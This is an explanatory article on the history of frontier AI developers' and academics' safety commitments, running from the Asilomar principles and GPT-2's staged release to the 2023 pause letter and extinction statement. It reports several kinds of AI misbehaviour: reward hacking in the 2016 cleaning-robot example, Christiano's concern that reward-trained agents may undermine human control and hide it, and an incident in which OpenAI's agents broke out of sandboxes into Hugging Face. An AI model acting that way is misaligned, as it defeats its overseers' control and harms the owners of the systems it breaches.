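# Frontier AI developers and academic researchers on AI safety commitments

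## Who the parties are and what a safety commitment is

AI safety commitments are public promises by the companies that build the most capable AI models. A company may promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, publish the test results, guard the model against theft, or withhold it until safeguards are ready. Since the 2010s, these companies and the academics who study AI have argued over what these promises should contain, how reliable they are, and how fast the technology should advance.

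Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Academic researchers are scientists whose main post is at a university or a non-profit research institute.

### What each side has that the other lacks

Companies now build nearly all of the leading models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), lists 95 notable models for 2025. Industry produced 87 of them (92%), academia alone produced one, and the two together produced five. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand, on grounds such as a technical advance, historical importance or a high citation count, so the 92% is not industry's share of all AI models.

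Unequal access to computing power is a main driver of the divide in AI research, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85% had no budget to rent more in the cloud. Companies also have more money. Among the US computing departments in Allen and Taufer's figures, research spending at the 90th percentile reached $45.5 million a year. Meta put $14.3 billion into a single data-labelling firm, Scale AI, in June 2025, according to *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025).

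Companies also have information about their models that outsiders cannot get. According to Strauss, Moure and colleagues in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), this includes logs of how people use the models, reports of safety incidents, the data and methods that shaped a model's behaviour, and the results of internal tests. They argue that outsiders can hardly verify a company's safety claims without this information.

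Academic researchers do not answer to a developer's investors. Their papers usually go through peer review, in which other specialists examine the work before a journal or conference accepts it. A developer can describe its own model in a blog post without peer review, or publish nothing. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, surveyed US adults and found university AI researchers among the sources they trust for guidance on AI safety, though one adult in five trusted nobody. On the question of who should decide how advanced AI develops, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations. The institute has a stake in that result because it campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI.

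Academics' independence has limits because those who study frontier models need access to them. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that offer academics AI models or computing power on public terms. Two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, ran six of the ten. A company that hands out the credits and accounts has some say in who studies its products. Strauss and colleagues add that research partnerships often require the company's approval before publication.

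These differences show up only partly in what each side studies. Strauss and colleagues compared safety and reliability papers from five companies and six US universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The universities published 795 papers and the companies 383, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each cited far more than any of the six universities. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical and financial uses, persuasion or misinformation. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' low share largely to commercial incentives, since a company has little to gain from publicising its own product's faults. Because the universities' share was also low, incentives can be only part of the explanation. The universities' lack of data on products in use is probably another part.

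### Careers on both sides

Many of the best-known people in the argument have worked for both AI companies and universities. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, joined Google after it bought his start-up in 2013 and then split his time between the company and the University of Toronto, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. He left in May 2023, partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence, as Brown reported for the MIT Sloan School of Management. He also wanted to be free to discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", though he said the company had behaved very responsibly, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023).

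Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, held academic and company posts at the same time for twelve years. He has taught at New York University since 2003, and in December 2013 he became founding director of the AI research laboratory at Facebook, now Meta. In November 2025 he told staff that he would leave the company at the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). He disagreed with Meta more about the direction of research than about its dangers. Smith describes Meta turning towards quick releases of language models, which LeCun thought would never reason or plan as people do, while former employees complained that long-term research was declining.

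Zico Kolter is a professor who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2024, OpenAI also made him chair of the board committee that reviews the safety of its models.

Among new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who went into industry, academia or government, 65% chose industry in 2024, down from 77% in 2022, according to Stanford HAI. The number entering industry rose only slightly, from 280 to 288, while the number staying in academia rose from 79 to 145. That increase is hard to reconcile with the common claim that companies are draining universities of talent.

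### Forms of commitment, from weakest to strongest

The word "commitment" can refer to a promise to develop AI for the benefit of humanity or to a legal duty to report a dangerous incident. The two differ in who can tell whether the company met the commitment and in what happens if it did not.

| Form | What it contains | Who can check it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of principle | A general aim, such as AI that is safe and benefits everyone | Hardly anyone, because it rarely names a specific act | Nobody |
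| Signed voluntary commitment | Named acts that a company promises to carry out, often jointly with rivals and at a government's invitation | Anyone, where the act leaves a public trace; otherwise only the company | Nobody in law; critics and customers can embarrass the company |
| Company safety framework | A published policy linking what a model can do to the safeguards it must have | The company, and any outside testers it lets in | The company's own managers and board |
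| Code of practice | Detailed measures that a regulator accepts as a way of meeting a legal duty | The regulator, which can ask for documents | The regulator, through the law behind the code |
| Statute | Duties that apply whether or not the company agrees | Regulators and courts | Regulators and courts, through fines or orders |

Statements of principle, signed pledges and company frameworks are normally voluntary, meaning no law enforces them. One such pledge is the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which developers promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. A framework sets capability thresholds. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help in making a biological weapon, decides what test result would show that a model has it, and specifies the stronger safeguards or the halt that must follow. The same company usually sets the threshold, runs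 the test, interprets the result and can revise the policy.

A code of practice falls between a voluntary promise and a law. Signing the European Union's code for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Legislators can also make a voluntary practice mandatory, as California did in 2025 when it required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and allowed the state's attorney general to seek penalties.

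This order ranks commitments by how binding they are, not by how much they require. A statute may require only publishing a document, while a voluntary framework may call for a halt to development.

Some arrangements do not fit the ladder. OpenAI gave Kolter's committee, together with the full board, authority to delay a model's release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. On its own, that was a rule the company had made for itself. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI adopt a new, more profit-friendly structure. The agreements also include a promise that safety decisions will come before financial ones. State officials thus gained a stake in OpenAI's internal procedure without a new statute.

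Outsiders still know little about how the procedure works. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee can request delays, but he would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy non-profit Encode and a critic of OpenAI, thought the agreements might matter a great deal or might be only "words on paper".

A third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or practices, can help narrow that gap. Some evaluators now have continuing, employee-like access inside a company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. An evaluator can find and report a broken promise but has no power to punish the developer for it.

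### Where positions differ

Most disputes over safety commitments are about how large the risks are and which deserve attention first, whether a developer's promises are enough without outside checks, and how fast companies should train and release new models.

Estimates of the risks vary widely. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026, put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explains the risk in two steps. Once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, each improvement yields more and better automated researchers, who make the next improvement sooner. This loop, called recursive self-improvement, could lead quickly to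 superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Meanwhile, developers train AI agents to collect as much reward as they can, which may teach the agents to undermine human control and hide that they are doing so. Christiano calls the percentages subjective beliefs, says he has no model that would make them precise, and regards the evidence on how strong the loop would be as very uncertain.

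LeCun told Forlini (2026) that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Christiano considers recent incidents public evidence that the danger is more than theoretical. LeCun blamed badly built sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and called such failures entirely preventable. They disagree about whether such incidents show faulty containment, which better engineering can fix, or a tendency in the agents that will become harder to contain as they improve. This disagreement does not divide companies from universities, since Hinton and Bengio are deeply worried, and so are Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

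There is a related disagreement about which risks should come first. Strauss and colleagues want more attention paid to harms from products already in use, such as misleading medical answers and chatbots that encourage dependence. Kolter counts users' mental health as a safety matter alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. A commitment that covers only catastrophic risks will address Christiano's main worry but leave out much of what concerns the others.

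The two professions differ more clearly in how much they trust companies. AI experts at universities are much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies will use AI responsibly, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*. Academics also have less and less to inspect. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the code used to train them, which Stanford HAI says limits outsiders' ability to validate safety claims. Companies have reasons to keep records closed, including trade secrets, users' privacy and the risk that a candid incident log could invite lawsuits. But some people inside companies also want proof. On joining OpenAI's board, Christiano wrote that the world should judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

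The main proposals on the speed of AI development are a pause, which temporarily stops training of more capable models, and pacing, which limits how fast capabilities advance without stopping them. In September 2026, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down and called for global standards, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). Just under two-thirds of the US adults in the Future of Life Institute survey supported an immediate pause until developers can prove that advanced AI is safe.

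A person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answers to the others. LeCun dismisses the risk of human extinction from AI, but he also thinks many AI companies lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity, a view that gives little reason to trust their assurances.

### Why one company hesitates to slow down alone

Suppose two equally strong companies both believe that faster progress makes a disaster more likely. If one of them spends six extra months on testing, customers move to its rival's newer model, and investors and staff may follow. The company bears these losses alone, while the delay makes everyone somewhat safer, including the rival. The risk falls only partly because the rival hasn't slowed down. The rival faces the same choice, so both may keep racing even though each would prefer that both slowed down.

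More competitors make the problem worse, since each company's restraint then removes a smaller part of the danger. OpenAI released 19 of the notable models of 2025, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. China accounted for 30 and the United States for 50, so even a slowdown by every American developer would not slow a large part of the field. A company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals has another reason to continue, because slowing down would let a less careful one take the lead, but this argument is weakened by the fact that every company can believe it about itself.

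Competitive pressure appears to influence developers, although none of the evidence isolates its effect. O'Brien notes that critics have accused OpenAI of rushing out products to stay ahead after ChatGPT set off a commercial boom. Meta moved further towards rapid releases after its Llama 4 model lagged behind competitors.

The remedy depends on what the companies want. Trustworthy inspection might be enough if each would willingly slow down once it was sure the others had. If each would rather keep advancing while the others wait, someone must also be able to penalise a company that breaks the agreement, and voluntary commitments give nobody that power.

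Christiano thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries. Until that happens, he thinks a single developer can still help by strengthening its safeguards, publishing evidence of whether they work, helping write shared standards and, where necessary, slowing its own development.

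## 2015 to 2022: shared principles and the first disputes over releasing models

In the mid-2010s, company and university researchers often made the case for AI safety together. In January 2015, leading figures from both groups signed an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable, as Galef reported in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). The agreement came under strain in 2019, when OpenAI declined to publish its new language model in full.

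### A joint research agenda

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed problems that researchers could start working on at once. Three of its six authors, including Dario Amodei (now at Anthropic), worked at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories. The other three were at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley (Paul Christiano).

They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and illustrated five kinds of failure with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase in its path (a side effect), and one rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision (reward hacking). The robot cannot ask the staff about every object before throwing it away, so people can supervise only a fraction of its decisions. While learning, it might try putting a wet mop in an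 electrical socket. Habits that were safe in an office might also be dangerous in a factory.

Amodei and colleagues avoided scenarios about superintelligence because they thought these led to speculation without precision. That probably made the agenda easier to share, since a sceptic about superintelligence could still want a robot that didn't knock over a vase. But they proposed experiments rather than duties, and no company promised anything by contributing. They also defined accidents by what the designer wanted, which leaves out harm from a system that does exactly what its owner intends, although they said they strongly supported separate work on fairness, privacy and economic effects.

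### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute brought together researchers from companies and universities, economists, lawyers and philosophers at Asilomar, California. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers condensed existing reports on AI into a draft list and surveyed the attendees for changes. At the meeting, small groups reworked the draft, sometimes producing competing versions of a principle, and the organisers then polled everyone on each version. The final list had 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

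Principle 5 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), on race avoidance, reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Principle 22 calls for strict controls on systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves. Under principle 23, developers should build superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for all humanity rather than one state or organisation. The document shows 5,720 signatures. According to the institute, California's legislature unanimously endorsed the principles in August 2018.

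A 90% threshold favours wording that few people object to, and signatories could read the same sentence in very different ways. Principle 19 is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it as a scientist but disliked the hint that superhuman AI was close. He thought this distracted from more likely problems, such as job losses and terrorists' use of AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville saw the same principle as a reason to assume that AI would become as capable as possible and to prepare for that.

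None of the principles specifies what counts as cutting a corner or who would decide whether a company had done so.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In 2018, OpenAI made a more specific promise in its Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, the company wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and it feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

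The idea was that the leading developer has less reason to hurry if its nearest rival stops competing and offers to help. It could then spend extra months on testing without losing its lead. This partly addressed the problem of slowing down alone, because OpenAI accepted in advance that it might have to stop competing.

OpenAI would have had to judge the other project's values, caution and chance of success, but rivals keep much of the relevant information secret. A rival that OpenAI considered reckless would not qualify, so the race would continue when it was most dangerous. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

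In early 2023, OpenAI still cited the clause as a safeguard against racing. In April 2026, Altman published new principles, *Our principles* (2026), which dropped the promise to step aside, according to Euronews (2026). OpenAI has kept the Charter on its website with the clause intact, so it is unclear whether the promise still holds.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to lead it to publish less of its research. Less than a year later, the company cited that prediction when it held back GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in a text. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training.

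OpenAI published *Better language models and their implications* on 14 February 2019. The company released a technical paper and a much smaller version of its model GPT-2, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped the delay would give the field time to discuss when to publish such work.

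At first OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted a plan it called "staged release", according to MIT Technology Review.

| 2019 | Largest version released to the public | What else OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes of the model; access to the two larger ones for selected partners |
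| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting text written by GPT-2 |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the process, puts the total delay at nine months. During that time, Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin studied the model as research partners, while other academics had to wait.

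One objection was that outsiders could not check the results. Hugh Zhang of Stanford's language-processing group argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that research claims are credible only if others can replicate them. OpenAI's reputation might protect it from doubt, but other laboratories could copy its secrecy without having earned the same trust. He also thought openness was the better defence against fake text, because he expected people to learn to distrust machine-written text as they had learned to distrust photographs once Photoshop was widely known. He suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date if it still wanted a delay.

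Anima Anandkumar, a research director at the chip company Nvidia, told VentureBeat that withholding the model would hurt students and academics with few resources and do little to stop malicious users. The published paper already gave a capable group enough information to reproduce it.

Other critics thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning academic whose blog post Zeus News reproduced, considered GPT-2 good but ordinary work that any of dozens of laboratories might have produced within a month or two. If so, withholding it achieved nothing but publicity. Lipton had trained a model to fabricate product reviews in 2015. He accepted that fake text was a danger and thought OpenAI's concern might be genuine, but he called a publicity stunt the wrong way to start a serious discussion. The EFF, a digital-rights group, said OpenAI could have handled the announcement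 much better, whether or not it was right to withhold the model. OpenAI had let journalists try the full model before publication, and the researcher Matt Gardner complained to The Next Web that researchers had not seen it.

OpenAI had defenders outside the company too. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could not progress sustainably unless developers considered how people might misuse their models. Within the company, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage told VentureBeat that they were being cautious because they were not confident that good uses would outweigh bad ones.

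When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. In a Cornell survey, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version released in August, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. But the Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, while OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate to be useful in practice.

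The finding on misuse is weaker than it sounds, because Solaiman and colleagues had watched public forums, where they could expect to find amateurs and spammers but not state-backed groups. The absence of visible misuse could also mean either that the delay had worked or that GPT-2 had never been very dangerous. Altman later leaned towards the second explanation. According to The Decoder, he wrote in his 2026 principles that the fears had been overblown in hindsight, though they led OpenAI to deploy models gradually.

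Lipton was right that others could build a model like GPT-2. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. But OpenAI's example, or the debate around it, influenced some researchers. A student at the Technical University of Munich dropped his plan to publish a replica after talking to other researchers, and the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the largest versions of their model, GROVER.

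Delaying release also had drawbacks. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) describes a doctor at Imperial College London who, once the model was released, needed only 24 hours to adapt it to write scientific abstracts. A full release at the start would have made that possible much earlier.

### "Stochastic Parrots" and Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

The critics of the GPT-2 decision wanted OpenAI to share more. In 2020, another group of researchers questioned whether companies should keep building larger language models. The group included Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team.

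In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues began with the environmental harm from large language models. They cited an estimate that one especially compute-intensive training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. They argued that the people who suffer most from climate change are among those least likely to benefit from the models. Rising seas threaten the Maldives, for example, but companies were not building comparable systems for its language, Dhivehi.

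Bender and colleagues also objected to the training data. Text from the internet over-represents young people and rich countries, and the datasets had grown too large to document properly, so developers could not know which prejudices their models were learning. Fluent output made this worse because readers tend to see meaning and understanding where there is none. They wanted developers to weigh the environmental impact and financial cost first, and to collect only as much data as they could document.

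A model can cause all these harms while working as its owner intends, so many of them are not the kind of accident that Amodei and colleagues had studied. Gebru had earlier written that she worried about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community", not about machines taking over the world, according to Simonite (2021) in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*.

In late November 2020, Google executive Megan Kacholia told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru offered to take her name off if Google explained who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once she had prepared her team. She also emailed an internal mailing list for women, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected the conditions and, citing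 that email, ended Gebru's employment sooner than Gebru had proposed. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google maintains that she resigned.

Gebru and Google also disagree about the review. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed Gebru's email and a reply to staff from Jeff Dean, Google's head of research. Gebru wrote that she had alerted the public relations and policy staff before starting the paper and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. She learned of the objections through a confidential document that her manager could read to her but not hand over. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for feedback. He said the paper ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased.

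Any peer reviewer might make Dean's complaint about missing research, but authors can usually fix such gaps by revising, and Gebru had asked how she could revise the paper. According to Gebru, the confidential document also included the claim that Google had engineered its own language models to avoid the problems she described, which is as much a defence of the company's products as a criticism of her scholarship. Simonite reports that many AI researchers who read the draft found it neither controversial nor particularly remarkable. A peer-reviewed conference published the paper in March 2021, with no Google affiliation on it. None of this proves that Google acted for commercial reasons, and Dean could also be right about the deadline.

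MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a protest letter by early December. In February 2021, Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying she had taken confidential documents out of the company. Simonite's sources said she had used a script to collect her notes on alleged discrimination.

For many academics, the affair raised the question of who controls research into AI's harms. Schwab (2021) argued that large technology companies did, in *Timnit Gebru’s ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics*. Simonite compared AI with chemicals and mining, where independent experts are wary of company-funded research on pollution. In AI ethics, companies employed many of the leading researchers and paid for conferences and grants. This criticism concerned harm that people were already suffering and companies'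 power to limit what their staff published about it. It resurfaced in the arguments over the 2023 pause letter.

### Promises and secrecy by late 2022

OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages. It announced the successor, GPT-3, in 2020 but kept the model private, selling access through an interface that let customers send it text and receive replies. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) describes this as OpenAI's second break with earlier norms on releasing models. Keeping GPT-3 private could limit misuse, but it also protected a product, and outsiders could not tell how much each reason mattered to OpenAI.

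By late 2022, signatories of the Asilomar principles had endorsed cooperation on safety standards, and OpenAI had promised in its charter to help a careful rival that was about to reach AGI. Neither document required a company to run a particular test before releasing a model or to hold back a model that failed. Outsiders could confirm that OpenAI had eventually released GPT-2 by downloading it, but they could not establish whether a developer was cutting corners on safety, how close any company was to AGI, or what else internal reviewers had stopped researchers from publishing.

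## 2023: the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit

OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable language model at the time, in March 2023. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Asilomar meeting, published an open letter asking developers to stop training more powerful models. By November, the heads of three leading companies had signed a warning about human extinction from AI, fifteen companies had made written promises to the White House, and the British government had hosted the first international summit on AI safety.

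### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and the letter urged governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new AI regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research.

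The pause letter based its case partly on earlier promises. The Asilomar principles had called for planning and managing advanced AI with care, and the letter said that nobody was doing so. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit the growth of computing power. The letter replied, "We agree. That point is now."

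Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were the most famous signatories. The academics included Yoshua Bengio; Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI; and the psychologist Gary Marcus of New York University. The letter started with more than 1,000 signatures and later reached 31,810. Musk's foundation was also a major donor to the institute, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

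The requested pause was narrower than some critics assumed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it did not cover all AI research or the use of systems already on the market. But it was hard to tell which systems it did cover. Margaret Mitchell, who had joined the AI company Hugging Face after Google fired her in 2021, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The FAQs referred to models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test, since a well-trained small model can outperform a bigger one. OpenAI had also not disclosed GPT-4's size. Developers find out how capable a model is mainly by training and testing it, so a company could start a training run without knowing whether the pause covered it.

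### Replies from OpenAI, the "Stochastic Parrots" authors and two sceptics

Sam Altman responded to the letter in April at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He agreed with parts of it, including the need for caution and more rigorous safety work, but did not think the letter was "the optimal way to address it", according to Fox News' *Elon Musk to Tucker Carlson*. He said OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4's safety after training ended and before releasing the model. He also complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", and said OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported.

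OpenAI did the six months of testing Altman described after it had built the model, whereas the signatories wanted to delay building. His statement about the successor described OpenAI's plans at the time and left the company free to start training at any point.

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors objected for different reasons, even though the letter cited their "Stochastic Parrots" paper in its first footnote. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from harm that companies were already causing. It listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without permission, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought that treating software as a mind obscured the accountability of the people who build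 it.

Gebru and colleagues wanted laws that would make developers disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and answer for their products' output. They agreed with the signatories that "unelected tech leaders" should not make decisions about AI. But they did not want to leave those decisions to academics either, whom they considered largely dependent on Silicon Valley money. They wanted a say for the people most affected, such as artists whose work companies had used, gig workers, and staff traumatised by filtering the models' output.

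Gebru and colleagues went too far in claiming that the letter addressed none of these harms. Its signatories had warned about machine-made propaganda and asked for watermarking, which Gebru and colleagues also supported. Their objection to the pause itself was stronger, because stopping the training of new models for six months would have kept every existing product on the market and left in place the working conditions and data practices behind it.

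Yann LeCun, then at Meta and New York University, and Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, thought a pause would do harm. LeCun called it "a new wave of obscurantism" in a public conversation transcribed as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*. He favoured regulating products that reach the public, as governments do with drugs and aircraft, but saw no point in regulating research, which might produce the knowledge needed to make AI safer. He also thought it premature to design safeguards for human-level AI before anyone had a plausible blueprint for it, just as nobody could have designed seat belts before cars existed. He said cars and aircraft had become safer gradually, as people discovered what went wrong.

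LeCun's distinction helped his case less than it seems to, because later in the conversation he described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as product development, not research. By his own rule, governments could therefore regulate that work if it endangered the public, although he wanted them to step in when a small trial showed real harm.

Ng objected that a pause would delay better models that would help people in education and health care. He argued that developers would not stop voluntarily while they were competing with one another, and he wrote on Twitter that a government-imposed pause would be "awful innovation policy", as Fortune (2023) reported. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, he added that six months would make little difference when artificial general intelligence was decades away.

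That last argument depends on how far off artificial general intelligence is. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, noted in September 2023 that a public forecasting site expected it in 2026, and that company leaders had shortened their estimates to a year or two. If these forecasts were right, six months was a substantial part of the time left to prepare.

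Tegmark also rejected LeCun's distinction between products and research. He told the journalist Reed Albergotti that governments already restrict research on dangerous viruses because harm can begin in the laboratory (*Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, Albergotti, 2023). When Albergotti objected that viruses had escaped despite the rules, Tegmark replied that this called for stronger rules. Ng accepted part of this reasoning. He thought scientists had been right to contain research on recombinant DNA after 1975, because a new disease could plausibly escape and would be hard to recall. Unlike Tegmark, he considered a comparable escape by an AI system implausible for decades or longer.

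### What happened during the six months

The developers did not pause. In May, Google (2023) announced a new model, PaLM 2, and said that its next one, Gemini, was "still in training". Outsiders could not yet tell whether Gemini would be more powerful than GPT-4, and therefore whether training it breached the proposed pause. In July, Musk launched his own AI company, xAI.

Some of the letter's best-known supporters had expected this. Musk said in June that he "didn’t think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but had wanted to put his view on record, according to Fortune (2023). Tegmark also said he had never expected an immediate pause, and told Albergotti that his main aim had been to let people discuss slowing down without being dismissed as scaremongers.

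The letter probably did more for that aim than for the pause. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the institute pointed to hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law. But the letter was only one possible cause. Millions of people had started using ChatGPT a few months earlier, and the EU had been working on its law since 2021. Marcus saw "lots of photo opportunities" but no new laws, and no major company had committed to being open about its training data.

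Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios for *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that the signatories were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers whose cooperation they needed. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter as the institute's executive director, now saw the British summit as the best chance of "slowing down" AI, a more modest aim than the letter's six-month pause.

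### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, published a statement that developers were willing to sign. The signatories said in a single sentence, printed in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other large-scale dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept the statement short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

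Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the extinction statement, as did Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and professors from Chinese universities. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed when it appeared, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). Meta's leaders had not, which fitted LeCun's view that such fears were misguided.

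By signing the extinction statement, the heads of three leading developers accepted that AI might cause human extinction and that preventing it deserved worldwide attention. This was significant because LeCun and Ng were dismissing such scenarios as unrealistic at the time. Their signatures also made it harder to describe the concern as an invention of outsiders who did not understand the industry.

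The statement contained no request for action, such as a pause, a law, inspections or funding, and it did not specify whether companies, governments or someone else should reduce the risk. It also gave no probability of extinction, so someone who put the risk at one in a thousand and someone who put it at one in three could both sign it, though they might want very different policies.

Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking nuance, yet signed a 22-word statement with little more nuance. The statement's lack of detail may have allowed him to sign it. A company could endorse it without changing its plans, whereas endorsing the pause letter would have obliged it to stop a training run. The presence of so many executives among the signatories did little to reassure Bender and Gebru, who thought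 talk of powerful machine minds helped the industry by making its products sound more impressive.

### The White House commitments

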